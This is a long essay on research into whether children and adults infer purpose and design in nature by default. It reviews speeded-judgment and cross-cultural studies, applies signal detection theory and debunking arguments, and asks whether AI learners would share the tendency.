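The evolutionary case applies to a learner only if misses have harmed that learner, or its ancestors, more than false alarms have. It isn't enough that the learner can recognize agents or lives among them. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best threshold for responding is a 50% probability that an agent is present, and if false alarms are more harmful, the threshold should be higher.

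Food aversions show how closely a bias can follow such a history. Many animals with varied diets will avoid a food for a long time after getting sick once, even if the food was harmless. Haselton and Nettle point out that vampire bats, which drink only fresh blood from live animals, don't form these aversions. They are unlikely to swallow spoiled food, so they would gain little from the aversions.

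The harm also has to come from the right kind of mistake. Animals that often died because they overlooked predators would tend to evolve a readiness to detect predators. The same argument would explain a readiness to infer makers, in a child or an AI system, only if overlooking a maker had also led to bad outcomes.

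## Whether the tendency survives schooling, disbelief and culture

Most educated adults deny that rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them. They may have outgrown the idea, as Piaget would have expected, or they may still be drawn to it and have learned to overrule it. Kelemen thinks they are still drawn to it. If she is right, the idea should appear in people who have had little science teaching, have lost what they learned, or have no time to use it. It should also appear in countries where few people grow up hearing that God made the world.

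Most researchers have asked adults only whether natural things have a purpose. Few have also asked whether someone made those things, and even fewer have asked who the maker was and what the maker wanted.

### Adults with little schooling

Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, looked for adults who had learned almost no science. Such adults are hard to find in the United States, where school is compulsory, so they went to a Romani community outside a small city in Romania. Sixteen participants averaged less than six years of school, and 12 of them reported no science lessons. Another 19 averaged nearly 12 years of school, with at least four years of science. Both groups answered Kelemen's questions about pointy rocks and prehistoric animals. The questions were in Romanian, which distinguishes "because" from "so that" much as English does.

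Roma adults with little schooling chose purpose-based explanations for non-living things more often than their schooled neighbours and American undergraduates. So growing up isn't enough to end the preference. Most of these adults worked in factories, on farms or in construction, so they weren't cut off from modern life. Casler and Kelemen add that Roma beliefs about spirits concern people and their relationships, and that nobody has reported Roma treating rocks or ponds as persons.

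However, nobody assigned these adults to stay in school or leave it. Those who stayed may have come from different families or had more practice with test questions. Supporters of the relational account would also say that school teaches people which kind of answer a tester wants. Even if schooling did make the difference, the result shows only that people who haven't learned how rocks form tend to choose explanations based on purpose, not that people who have learned it are still drawn to them. The participants judged only what things are for, so their answers aren't evidence that they believed in a maker.

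### When knowledge fades

Alzheimer's disease lets researchers study people who once had the relevant knowledge. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, Lombrozo expected dementia to weaken adults' beliefs about causes, so that any preference for purposes those beliefs had suppressed would return. Lombrozo and Zaitchik gave a short first report in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease* (2006), and the full study, with Kelemen, followed in 2007.

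Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, summarize the full study. Patients and healthy elderly people judged purposes and physical causes for various natural things. Some of the purposes were scientifically acceptable (eyes exist so that people and animals can see) and others were not (rain exists so that plants and animals have water). The patients accepted more of the unacceptable purposes than the healthy people did, and more often preferred them to the physical causes. They were no more likely to mention a creator, so the study supports the claim that people think natural things have purposes, but not the claim that people think someone made them.

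The patients may have lost knowledge of what is alive as well as knowledge of causes. In Zaitchik and Solomon's *Animist thinking in the elderly and in patients with Alzheimer’s disease*, most patients said that things such as the sun or fire were alive, and half said the same of things like cars and lamps. Someone who thinks the sun is alive might suppose that its heat has a purpose, as a heartbeat does. The patients' belief in such purposes would then come from confusion about what is alive. It is also hard to believe that every idea that surfaces in dementia is a lifelong default, because that would include the idea that lamps are alive.

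Shtulman and Harrington report that patients with the disease do as well as healthy people on equally demanding physical reasoning tasks, so the disease doesn't simply make them careless.

### Students and scientists in a hurry

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by hurrying healthy people, because they can choose at random who has to hurry. In their first experiment, Kelemen and Rosset divided 121 undergraduates into three groups. One group had very little time to judge each sentence, another had a little more, and the third had no limit. As described earlier, the hurried students accepted more unwarranted purposes, such as the one about the sun's heat, but made no more mistakes on the control sentences.

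The controls included false physical explanations such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". If hurried students had been pressing keys at random, saying yes to everything or running out of time to read, they would have made more mistakes on these as well. (Liquin and Lombrozo's hurried participants did make more.)

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, gave physical scientists a similar test. According to Bostonia (2013), Boston University's magazine, the 80 scientists came from universities such as Harvard, Yale and MIT. They judged 100 one-sentence explanations, 30 that stated unwarranted purposes and 70 controls, and some had only 3.2 seconds for each. Overall, the scientists accepted fewer unwarranted purposes than undergraduates or other graduates of the same age. But the hurried scientists accepted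 more than the unhurried ones, though they still did well on the controls.

In a second study, the scientists accepted about as many unwarranted purposes as humanities scholars did. This counts against the idea that people use purposes to fill gaps in their knowledge of causes, since a physicist knows much more than a historian about why the sun is hot. Long education of any kind seems to reduce the tendency, perhaps because it teaches people to read carefully.

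Careless reading could explain much of the effect. One of the test sentences was "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe." Trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it, so the only false part is "so that". Someone with three seconds to answer may notice that both halves are true and belong together, and press the key for "true" before considering whether trees make oxygen for the animals' sake. The same person would reject the sentence about hills, because frozen floodwater has nothing to do with hills.

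The controls therefore rule out random answers but not this kind of loose reading. A better test would use false physical explanations made from two true and related facts, such as "it rains because the ground gets wet". If hurried people accepted these as readily as they accept false purposes, their mistake would be confusing cause with effect, which isn't specific to purpose. Liquin and Lombrozo mention another possibility, that purposes take less effort to process than causes, and cite as support evidence that people who tend to reflect less accept more purposes.

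### The 2025 replication

Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, also found the effect of hurrying in a study of moral judgment. In their first experiment, they excluded 58 undergraduates for failing attention checks or not finishing, which left 157. These students judged nine unwarranted purposes. Some had two seconds to answer, and the rest had to wait ten seconds before answering. The hurried students accepted 5.9 of the nine on average, and the others accepted 4.5.

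Even the students who had ten seconds to think accepted half of the purposes, so this doesn't look like a slip that people correct as soon as they have time. These students either believed that trees make oxygen for animals or thought the sentence was close enough to the truth.

Before the test, about half of the students had read a short text on when explanations by purpose are appropriate. Davenport and Coley had hoped that this would encourage students to think about purposes, but those who read it accepted an average of 4.7 of the nine, compared with 5.6 for those who read an unrelated passage. A few minutes' reading made about two thirds as much difference as the time limits did. Davenport and Coley suggest that the text made students wary of their own intuitions. It may also have shown them how strictly to interpret "so that", which would matter a great deal if they had been reading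 the sentences loosely.

The students also read stories in which a person's intention didn't match the outcome. In one, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. Davenport and Coley suspected that people who overattribute purpose would assume she meant to kill. But the text that led students to accept fewer purposes didn't change how often they misjudged her intention. Students who accepted more purposes were hardly more likely to base their moral judgments on the outcome, with correlations of about 0.1.

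A second experiment, with 134 online participants and no time limit, found a link in one of four comparisons. People who accepted more purposes judged accidental harm somewhat more harshly. Overall, people who accept purposes in nature don't seem generally readier to see intentions. However, participants had unlimited time to say what the woman intended, so a quick first impression could have gone unnoticed.

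### Asking whether any being made it

In the first study in *The divided mind of a disbeliever* (Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen, 2015), 352 adults in the United States and Canada looked at pictures and judged whether "any being purposefully made the thing in the picture". Some had only 865 milliseconds to answer each time, the average response time in a pilot test. The others were told to think long and carefully. Of the 352, 127 did not believe in God, gods or a higher power. The paper calls the other 225 religious, though they included people who were unsure.

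Each participant saw 120 pictures in random order. Forty showed natural things such as a giraffe, a mountain or a hurricane, and the other 80 were controls:

- Ten showed artifacts, such as scissors or a cello. The right answer was yes, so anyone who denied that things have makers just to avoid sounding religious would get these wrong.
- Sixty showed coloured shapes, and participants had instructions always to press "no" for these. This would expose anyone who was saying yes to everything.
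- Ten showed cartoon characters, such as Spiderman. The right answer was yes, because people draw cartoons, but the characters look like living things. Participants therefore couldn't just say no to anything that looked natural.

Other participants saw the same pictures but judged whether a human had made each thing. If hurried people just find it hard to deny that someone made a thing, they should also have said more often that humans made mountains.

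The second study repeated the experiment with 148 members of atheist and other secular organizations in North America. The third tested about 150 non-religious adults in Finland, where people talk about God much less than in the United States. The table shows how often each group said yes to the pictures of natural things.

| Participants | "Any being", unhurried | "Any being", hurried | "A human", unhurried | "A human", hurried |
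|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or unsure, North America | 64% | 80% | 13% | 14% |
| Non-religious, North America | 22% | 38% | 7% | 9% |
| Members of atheist groups | 3% | 16% | 1% | 4% |
| Non-religious, Finland | 12% | 22% | 3% | 8% |

In every group, people said yes to "any being" more often when they had to hurry, while yes answers to the question about humans increased much less. Hurrying had a similar effect for living and non-living things, so participants weren't just thinking of animals as the offspring of their parents. These results are the most direct evidence that adults have some tendency to think that someone made nature. They don't show who people think it was, because participants were told that the being's identity was unimportant and could change from one picture to the next.

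The size of the tendency depended heavily on what people believed about God, even when they answered in under a second. In the first study, the gap between believers and disbelievers was 42 percentage points with or without hurry, and hurried atheists still said no 84% of the time. If hurrying removed what people had learned and left a default that they all share, the gap should have narrowed.

Järnefelt and colleagues could reply that the task made it easy to say no, since that was the right answer for all 60 shapes. The atheists also knew the researchers wanted to study how non-religious people think about nature, so they may have been on guard. If so, they stayed on guard even at 865 milliseconds per picture.

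### Guesses and missing participants

Some of the hurried "yes" answers must have been guesses, and the control pictures give a rough idea of how many. Suppose that hurried participants guess at random a fraction $g$ of the time and otherwise answer as they would have without hurry. If the unhurried rate of yes answers is $u$, the hurried rate should be

$$(1-g)\,u+\frac{g}{2}$$

because half of the guesses will be yes. The same formula works for errors on the controls. For instance, the atheists wrongly said that nobody had made the artifacts 2% of the time without hurry and 9% with it, so $g$ comes to about 15%. Guessing at that rate would raise their yes answers for natural things from 3% to about 10%. Cartoons were harder, and errors on them imply more guessing.

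| Participants | Unhurried | Expected when hurried, judging by artifacts | Expected when hurried, judging by cartoons | Actual when hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or unsure, North America | 64% | 63% | 62% | 80% |
| Non-religious, North America | 22% | 26% | 30% | 38% |
| Members of atheist groups | 3% | 10% | 17% | 16% |
| Non-religious, Finland | 12% | 16% | 18% | 22% |

Guessing can't explain the increase among religious people, and it explains at most half of that among the non-religious North Americans. Among the atheists, it could explain about half of the increase or all of it. The cartoon answers probably make guessing look more common than it was, since a disbeliever might have said no to a cartoon donkey because it looked like a real one. The small increases on the question about humans also suggest that guessing was limited, although it is easier to decide that no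 human made a mountain than that no being of any kind did.

Järnefelt and colleagues excluded 166 people from the first study, 40 from the second and 56 from the third for answering too few questions or failing too many controls. Most came from the hurried groups. This partly undoes the random assignment, because the hurried people who remained were those who cope well with pressure. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated their analyses with everyone included. That is reassuring about the exclusions, but the repeated analyses also included the participants most likely to have been guessing.

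### What counts as a being

Participants may also have understood "being" loosely. The instructions listed God, humans and aliens as possible makers, but also Mother Nature, a mystical power and a spiritual force. Someone who thinks water carved a valley, and calls such processes Mother Nature, could say yes without believing in a maker. A hurried participant would have less time to decide whether Mother Nature counted as a being.

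People's other beliefs fit this suspicion. Järnefelt and colleagues measured "Gaia" beliefs, such as that the Earth is alive or that Nature is a powerful being. In all three studies, people with stronger Gaia beliefs said yes to natural things more often, whereas belief in God made a separate difference only in the first. The researchers regard Gaia beliefs as supernatural beliefs that people don't recognize as such. Some participants may have held them that way, but others may have been speaking figuratively.

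The researchers looked separately at the 138 non-religious people who rejected every statement about God and every statement about Gaia. When not hurried, these people almost never said that a being had made natural things (1% to 3% of the time). When hurried, they said so 23% of the time in the general North American sample, 17% in Finland and 5% among members of atheist groups. The members of atheist groups gave the same 5% figure when the question was about humans, so they showed no particular readiness to credit a nonhuman maker.

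Järnefelt and colleagues conclude that hurrying affected strict disbelievers much as it affected others, because they found no statistically reliable difference. But the groups were so small that they could easily have missed one. The general sample had only 17 strict disbelievers, spread over four conditions, and the averages imply that only about ten of the atheists were both hurried and answering the question about "any being".

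### Students in Beijing

These participants all lived in countries with a Christian past. Järnefelt, Zhu and colleagues gave the same task to 254 university students in Beijing (*Reasoning about nature's agency and design in the cultural context of China*, 2018). Half called themselves atheists, and only 5% were Christian or Muslim.

The students agreed 75% of the time that some being had made the natural things, but only 16% of the time that a human had. Hurrying raised agreement about "any being" by 13 points, from roughly 69% to 82%, judging by the averages. So the unhurried Chinese students, most of whom had no religion with a creator God, agreed a little more often than the unhurried religious North Americans.

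Such a high figure is a reason for caution. In Kelemen's theory, educated people overrule the idea of a maker when they have time to think, but these students mostly had not. Either they sincerely believed that someone had made mountains and giraffes, or the question meant something different to them.

The translation makes the second possibility likely. Chinese has no exact equivalent of "being" in this sense, so the researchers used a word that literally means "subject". For "just happened" they used a phrase meaning "appeared on its own", which they admit could suggest that a thing had made itself. The English instructions gave Mother Nature as an example of a maker, but the Chinese ones gave "the power of nature", so a student who thought that natural forces had formed the mountains had good reason to press "yes". The researchers argue that the students understood the task because they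 seldom said yes to the question about humans, but that shows only that they could tell humans apart from everything else.

Even if the answers were sincere, they may still reflect what the students had been taught. The students' agreement that Nature is a powerful being averaged 4.4 on a five-point scale. Agreement was so uniform that Järnefelt and colleagues couldn't test whether it explained the answers about makers. They found that students who more often took part in practices such as making offerings to ancestors were slightly more likely to say yes, whereas explicit religious and supernatural beliefs made no difference. The study is good evidence that people can come to see nature as made without learning about the God of the Bible, but not that they do so without learning about any powerful agent behind nature.

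The Chinese results also suggest that purposes and makers are separate ideas. In the study by Schachner and colleagues, other students in Beijing rejected purposes for natural things about as often as Western adults did. It would be odd for people who mostly think that a being purposefully made these things to deny that they are for anything. The comparison is loose because the two groups of students did different tasks, but the weak correlation among London schoolchildren also suggests that the ideas are separate.

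### Early lessons and quick answers

Guessing and loose reading probably explain only part of these results. If so, hurried adults are somewhat more drawn to purposes and makers than unhurried ones. But this wouldn't show that people infer purposes or makers by default, because learned answers can also come quickly.

Shtulman and Harrington show how common this is. They asked 104 college students and 48 older adults to judge 200 statements about ten subjects, including astronomy, germs and fractions, as quickly as they could. Both groups were slower when science contradicted an idea people usually acquire as children. For example, they took longer to confirm that air is made of matter than that rocks are. The older adults were just as accurate as the students but slowed down even more. Professional scientists slowed down too.

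Early ideas of many kinds, not just those about purpose, persist for decades after people learn they are wrong. At least some of these ideas come from other people. Many children hear from their parents, for example, that being cold can make a person sick, which was one of the statements. People also find fractions confusing because they learned whole numbers first.

Järnefelt and colleagues tried to rule out learning in another way. They reasoned that if talk of creation comes quickly to mind only because people have practised it, then hurrying should affect only believers. But disbelievers have usually heard the same stories. Most Finns belong at least nominally to the Lutheran church, and most Finnish families choose religious education for their children at school. Someone who learned at five that God made the world, and decided at fifteen that this was false, might well hesitate over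 a picture of a mountain. A hurried disbeliever's "yes" could therefore come from an early lesson as easily as from an untaught tendency.

Feeling drawn to an idea is also different from believing it. De Smedt and De Cruz interpret the findings using Immanuel Kant's view that some illusions of reason persist even after a person has recognized them as illusions. On this view, a physicist can keep finding it natural to treat the sun's heat as meant for living things without ever believing that it is.

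Kelemen thinks people are strongly disposed to form beliefs about purpose in nature, but that their physical, social and cultural surroundings bring those beliefs out. "We are not born with those ideas intact," she told Bostonia, a more moderate position than the word "default" suggests. The studies of adults are consistent with her view, and they make it hard to maintain that people simply outgrow such ideas. They can't show how much the surroundings contribute, because none of them tested a group of adults who had grown up without hearing of a creator, a spirit or a purposeful Nature.

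## What an inferred design gets right and wrong

A belief can be true even if children form it early and without teaching, and adults fall back on it when rushed. Whether people infer a designer by default is therefore a separate question from how reliable that inference is.

### Bias and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s, provides a way to measure how well someone recognizes designed things separately from how readily they say "designed". *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015) gives a short account of it. Applied to design, the theory assumes that every object makes an impression of some strength on the observer. Designed objects make a stronger impression on average, but some undesigned objects make a stronger impression than some designed ones. The observer says "designed" whenever the impression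 exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

Someone with a low criterion will score many hits but also many false alarms. This leaning towards "designed" is bias. Discrimination is how far apart the designed and undesigned objects are in the observer's impressions, wherever the cut-off lies. The usual measure of it is d′, or "d-prime":

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.25, 90% gives 1.28 and 10% gives −1.28. Suppose two people each recognize 90% of designed things. If the first says "designed" of 60% of undesigned things, her d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. If the second makes that mistake 10% of the time, his d′ is 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. Someone who says "designed" 90% of the time, whether or not the object was designed,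 has a d′ of zero.

Anderson imagines a spiritualist and a sceptic listening for faint voices in radio noise. The spiritualist hears 92% of the real voices and the sceptic 58%, but the spiritualist also hears voices in 48% of the clips that contain only noise, compared with 9% for the sceptic. They are about equally good at telling voices from noise, with d′ scores of 1.46 for the spiritualist and 1.54 for the sceptic.

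The evidence is mixed for Anderson's claim that real believers in the paranormal also differ from sceptics in bias and not in discrimination. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function*, a review of four decades of research, describes inconsistent results from seven experiments with unclear pictures. Where believers do report more faces or figures, *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* suggests that they may just be more inclined to say "yes" to any question.

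The London schoolchildren described earlier showed both discrimination and bias. Their hit rate of 87% and false-alarm rate of 42% give a d′ of about 1.3 and a clear leaning towards "made". These figures pool all the children's answers, so some children may have discriminated perfectly and others not at all. Adults show the same combination when they judge their own influence. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, participants said whether they were controlling a moving dot. They claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and 36% of the trials where they didn't. Their average d′ was 1.24, so they could tell the difference, but they leaned towards claiming control.

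Among the members of atheist groups who judged pictures, hurrying lowered d′ from about 3.9 to 2.3 but barely changed their leaning towards "made". They got worse at judging both mountains and scissors. If hurrying had only released a suppressed belief in makers, they should have said "yes" more often to mountains and about as often to scissors. The d′ figures are rough, because small errors in rates close to 0% or 100% change d′ a lot.

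Bias can improve accuracy when the expectation behind it is true. Szymanek and colleagues led some participants to expect more walkers made of dots than the clips contained, so the resulting bias didn't help them. But if 75% of the clips really had contained a walker, leaning towards "yes" would have improved their scores.

### The same bias in a world that someone built

If $p$ is the proportion of designed things, $H$ the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, the proportion of "designed" verdicts that are true is

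$$\frac{pH}{pH+(1-p)F}$$

Suppose a person says "designed" 90% of the time, whatever an object's origin. Among 1,000 objects of which 100 are designed, this person will call 90 designed objects and 810 undesigned ones "designed". Only 90 of those 900 "designed" verdicts are true, or 10%, the same as the proportion of designed objects in the collection. If all 1,000 objects are designed, all 900 verdicts are true.

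| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | True verdicts if 10% of things are designed | If half are designed | If all are designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.0 | 14% | 60% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 50% | 90% | 100% |

In the last column, the three people do equally well, although the first can't distinguish designed things from undesigned ones and is right by luck. A child who thinks rocks are pointy so that animals won't sit on them is wrong about ordinary rocks, but could be right about rocks in a video game, where somebody may have drawn the points to keep players off.

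A careful person can even do worse in such a world. Suppose someone recognizes 60% of designed things and mistakes 5% of undesigned things for designed ones. Where 10% of things are designed, this person judges about 92% of objects correctly, compared with 18% for someone who says "designed" 90% of the time regardless of the object. Where everything is designed, the careful person is right 60% of the time and the other person is right 90% of the time.

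People living in a fully designed world couldn't measure how well they tell designed things from undesigned ones, because they would have no undesigned things to mistake for designed ones. They would need to know of something outside that world, or something inside it that came about by accident.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a false alarm in our own world. De Smedt and De Cruz object to the name "promiscuous teleology" because it implies that children are wrong. They argue that this assumes nature has no purposes beyond the functions of living things' parts, a metaphysical claim that psychologists can't establish by experiment. They would prefer a neutral name, such as "broad-scope teleology". They have a point about the name, but researchers can still measure how well people tell designed things from undesigned ones by using objects whose origins the researchers control. If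 people said "designed" as often of spilled paint as of painted shapes, their judgments would be uninformative whether or not nature had a designer.

### What the maker wanted

Someone can be right that a thing has a maker but wrong about what the maker wanted. Kelemen offered two purposes for the pointy rock, keeping animals off and giving them somewhere to scratch. These would require makers with opposite aims, yet second graders accepted both kinds of purpose about equally often. Which purposes seem believable also varies with culture, as British and American children's answers about animals showed.

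Disagreement of this kind limits how many people can be right about the purpose. If a group divides evenly between two incompatible purposes, at most half are right, even if all of them are right that there was a maker. If the group divides evenly among four, at most a quarter are right.

People's explanations of important events vary in the same way. People may agree that an event happened for a reason but disagree about whose reason it was. De Smedt and De Cruz cite research in which three quarters of theists and half of atheists gave purposes for events in their lives. Such explanations may refer to God, karma, fate or the universe. The Azande of Africa know that a granary collapses because termites have eaten its supports, but they attribute its falling on a particular person to witchcraft.

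De Cruz and De Smedt (2010), in *Paley's iPod*, give an example in which there was a maker. During the Second World War, people in Papua New Guinea saw the American army's manufactured goods and took them for gifts from their ancestors. They were right that someone had made and sent the goods, but wrong about who and why. Some of their successors still perform rituals to attract more aircraft, so the mistake has affected what people do.

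People who see agents more readily may be worse at identifying them. *Paranoid and Teleological Thinking give rise to distinct Social Hallucinations in Vision* describes five online studies in which participants watched moving discs, and in some displays one disc (the "wolf") chased another (the "sheep"). People who scored higher on paranoia, or on the belief that events happen for a reason, more often reported a chase when there wasn't one. They were also worse at saying which discs were the wolf and the sheep. An exploratory analysis linked the belief that events happen for a reason particularly to misidentifying the wolf, the disc with the goal. These studies tested how people perceive agents in action, not how they infer a maker.

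People are better at working out what an object is when they know something about its maker. De Cruz and De Smedt describe an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds saw three upright ovals and one lying on its side, and heard that a child with a broken arm had drawn them as chickens and a pig. The children easily picked out the pig. In another experiment, preschoolers accepted an adult's claim that a key-shaped object was really a spoon only if the adult also claimed to have made it. These children treated the maker as an authority on what the object was, but in both experiments the crucial information came from what someone told the children, not from the object.

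People's beliefs about what a maker would want also affect whether they infer one. De Cruz and De Smedt discuss a candidate whose name comes first on the ballot 40 times out of 41. With two candidates and a fair draw, the chance of a result at least this lopsided is about one in 50 billion. As with the sorted blocks, people's suspicion of the clerk who arranged the ballots depends on more than improbability. They also know that undecided voters favour the first name on the list and that the clerk wants one party to win.

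De Cruz and De Smedt argue that we don't know what God would do, so people who infer a divine designer are implicitly relying on what they know about human ones. This seems right about God, but in other cases knowing how makers work can substitute for knowing what they want. Someone who finds an odd piece of metal in a field, for example, may recognize the marks of a file without knowing what the piece was for. If the maker were entirely unfamiliar, an observer would know neither its methods nor its aims.

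### The debunking argument

Philosophers have a general argument for distrusting beliefs that people would hold whatever the facts were. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out its usual form:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth about the matter.
3. Therefore the person's belief is unjustified.

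Kahane's simplest example is someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. The coin may give the right answer, but once she realizes that the toss is her only basis for the belief, she should give it up. The argument doesn't show that the belief is false, and it can apply to both sides of a dispute. A student who denies that anyone made the mountains only because the teacher would mark any other answer wrong is no better justified than one who says out of habit that someone made them.

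The debunking argument can apply to judgments of design to varying degrees. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, hearing an observer say "designed" should multiply the odds of design by the observer's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate. Rates of 90% and 10% multiply the odds by 9, while rates of 90% and 60% multiply them by 1.5. If the observer says "designed" 90% of the time whether or not the thing was designed, the odds stay the same, and this is the case the debunking argument describes.

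For the London children, the ratio is about two, but this measures how well they distinguish boats and hats from mountains and rivers. To know whether a child's answer about a mountain is evidence of whether someone made it, we would need to know how often the child says "made" about mountains that someone made and about mountains that nobody made. Researchers could start by mixing pictures of burial mounds with pictures of natural hills, though this would test only whether children can detect human makers. For divine makers, there is no agreed set of made and unmade examples to use.

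*Debunking Arguments against Theistic Belief* puts the argument differently, describing a general pattern in which the relevant mental faculties are "prone to error". Someone who always leans towards "designed" is prone to error in a world with few designed things but seldom makes an error in a fully designed one, and is equally insensitive to the facts in both. Kahane's version is more useful here because it explains why this person is only lucky to be right in the fully designed world.

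### Replies

An obvious reply is that the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. In *God and the Brain*, Clark (2019) recalls a professor who dismissed Christianity by diagnosing the apostle Paul with epilepsy, and compares this to telling opponents that they believe something only because of their politics or sex. In the book's foreword, Justin Barrett points out that every belief has causes, so finding the cause of a religious belief doesn't refute it. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala also think such arguments appear at first sight to commit the fallacy.

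Kahane accepts that many arguments of this kind are bad. Even if Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease, as some people have suggested, one would still have to answer the reasons he gave. The argument works only when the off-track process leaves no room for one that tracks the truth. So a person who believes in a designer may have better reasons, but those reasons can't depend on the same impression. William Paley's comparison of living things to a watch, for instance, won't help someone who finds it convincing only because animals already look designed.

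Whether reasons can play a role depends partly on how people arrive at the idea of design. De Cruz and De Smedt think people infer design from background information. In an experiment they cite, adults saw a strip of cloth with regularly spaced holes. They were more likely to call it a belt if told that someone had cut the holes on purpose than if told that a machine had made them by accident. The cloth was the same in both cases, so its appearance couldn't have made the difference.

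Hunt (2023), in *Why is the Teleological Argument so Popular?*, holds that people simply see living things as designed, or as being for something, much as they see a chair as a chair. Hunt's example is a perfectly spherical stone, which looks designed at once even though it has no working parts and does nothing useful. This might also be a very fast inference, since people know most natural stones are irregular. But Hunt's view fits the fact that organisms can still look designed to biologists who firmly believe they evolved. If the impression stays the same whatever a person learns about the object's origin, that is a reason to trust it less.

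Another reply is that evolution may have made people's judgments accurate because accurate beliefs helped our ancestors survive. *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* attributes this reply to the philosophers Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins. De Cruz and De Smedt (2016), in *Naturalizing natural theology*, agree that human faculties are generally sensitive to the world, partly because brains use too much energy to be worth having otherwise. Seeing red, for example, helps fruit-eating primates find ripe fruit. But they explicitly decline to conclude that the same faculties are reliable in arguments about God. Our ancestors could often find out whether they had correctly identified a tool, but they had no way to find out whether a mountain was designed.

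Thurow's (2016) review of De Cruz and De Smedt's book *A Natural History of Natural Theology* discusses three further replies from the book. The first is that anyone who calls these faculties unreliable about God assumes that God doesn't exist. Thurow answers that guessing is an unreliable way to reach a belief even when the guess is true. The same applies to someone who says "designed" no matter what, in a world where everything is designed.

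The second is that the argument would undermine too much. People's ideas about causes evolved in everyday surroundings, so if we can't trust them in theology, perhaps we can't trust them in physics either. Thurow borrows an answer from Wilkins and Griffiths. Scientists can derive predictions from a hypothesis and check them by observation, which is reliable enough, so they can gradually gain good reason to trust methods that evolution never tested. This suggests that an inferred design is more trustworthy when it can be tested in the same way. An archaeologist who thinks a chipped stone is a tool can look for wear along its edge, whereas a child who thinks a rock is pointy to keep animals off has no plan for checking.

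The third reply concerns how broadly to describe the process we are assessing. People are quite reliable at detecting agents in general, but perhaps not at detecting makers of universes. De Cruz and De Smedt say that we can't tell which description matters. Thurow thinks the narrower one matters once we have evidence about it. A man may have excellent eyesight, but if he learns that he confuses colours, he should doubt his judgments of colour. Thurow is persuasive here, because a child's skill at recognizing hats as artifacts shouldn't make us much more confident in the child's judgment about whether rivers were designed.

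De Cruz and De Smedt give the most weight to people's prior beliefs, and conclude that theists and atheists can disagree rationally about apparent design in nature. Suppose the impression of design multiplied the odds of a designer by 1.5. Someone who started at 50% would move to 60%, and someone who started at 1% would move to about 1.5%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. But if the impression would arise whether or not anyone had made the world, it shouldn't move either of them, and the first person's greater confidence must come from something other than the impression.

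## Whether an artificial learner would share the human default

Children grow up among people and tools, and hear talk about what the tools are for. AI systems learn under different conditions, so whether one would assume that things have a maker depends partly on which conditions produce this tendency in people.

The accounts discussed so far suggest five possible causes of the human default. In Kelemen's account, children see purpose in nature because they understand agents, live among made objects and don't know how rocks and rivers form. Everyday speech could also teach the habit, since people constantly say that things are "for" something. Guthrie and Barrett add an evolutionary history in which overlooking an agent did more harm than imagining one.

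The table shows whether three kinds of system meet these conditions. A language model learns by predicting the next word of text that people wrote. A self-play program learns a board game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The last column covers theorem provers, which search for proofs that a computer can check, and protein models, which predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

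| Possible cause | Language model | Self-play program | Theorem prover or protein model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of agents | Yes, from text about people | An opponent that tries to win | Little or none |
| Experience of made things | Descriptions of artifacts and of nature | A made board and made rules, with nothing else to compare | Prover: definitions that people wrote. Protein model: mostly evolved molecules |
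| Language about purposes | A great deal | None | None in bare formulas or sequences, some in labels and comments |
| Ignorance of mechanisms | Slight, since the text includes science | Total, outside the game | Nearly total, outside the subject |
| Costly misses | Not in next-word training, possibly later | For an opponent's threats, not for a maker | None obvious |

The columns overlap more than they appear to. Many theorem provers start as language models trained on ordinary text or code, so they belong in the first column whatever they do later. Even data about molecules contain traces of human activity. For example, biologists often attach a short run of the amino acid histidine to a protein to purify it, and these tags appear in the recorded sequences.

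Not knowing where something came from also affects a machine differently than a child. In Kelemen's account, children fall back on purpose because they want an explanation and have no other. A self-play program learns to predict good moves and the likely winner. It never has to predict the starting position, which is the same in every game, so not knowing where the board came from causes no errors for training to correct.

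As for costly misses, next-word training treats both kinds of mistake alike. Suppose that in a certain kind of passage, the next word refers to an agent a fraction $p$ of the time, and the model gives this outcome a probability $q$. Its average penalty is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. Expecting too many agents costs the model something, as does expecting too few. But $p$ is the rate in the text, not in the world. If people write about storms as though someone had sent them, a model that copies this habit is predicting accurately. Later training by reward can make the two mistakes unequal, and some language models do come to suspect tests.

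### Learning what an agent is

Of the five conditions, the concept of agents is the one researchers have studied most in machines. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned infant experiments on goals and efficiency into a test for computers. The system watches eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, for example going to the same one of two objects each time. It then sees an expected and an unexpected ending, and it passes if its predictions are further off for the unexpected one. The neural networks it tested had first trained on thousands of simpler videos of similar shapes.

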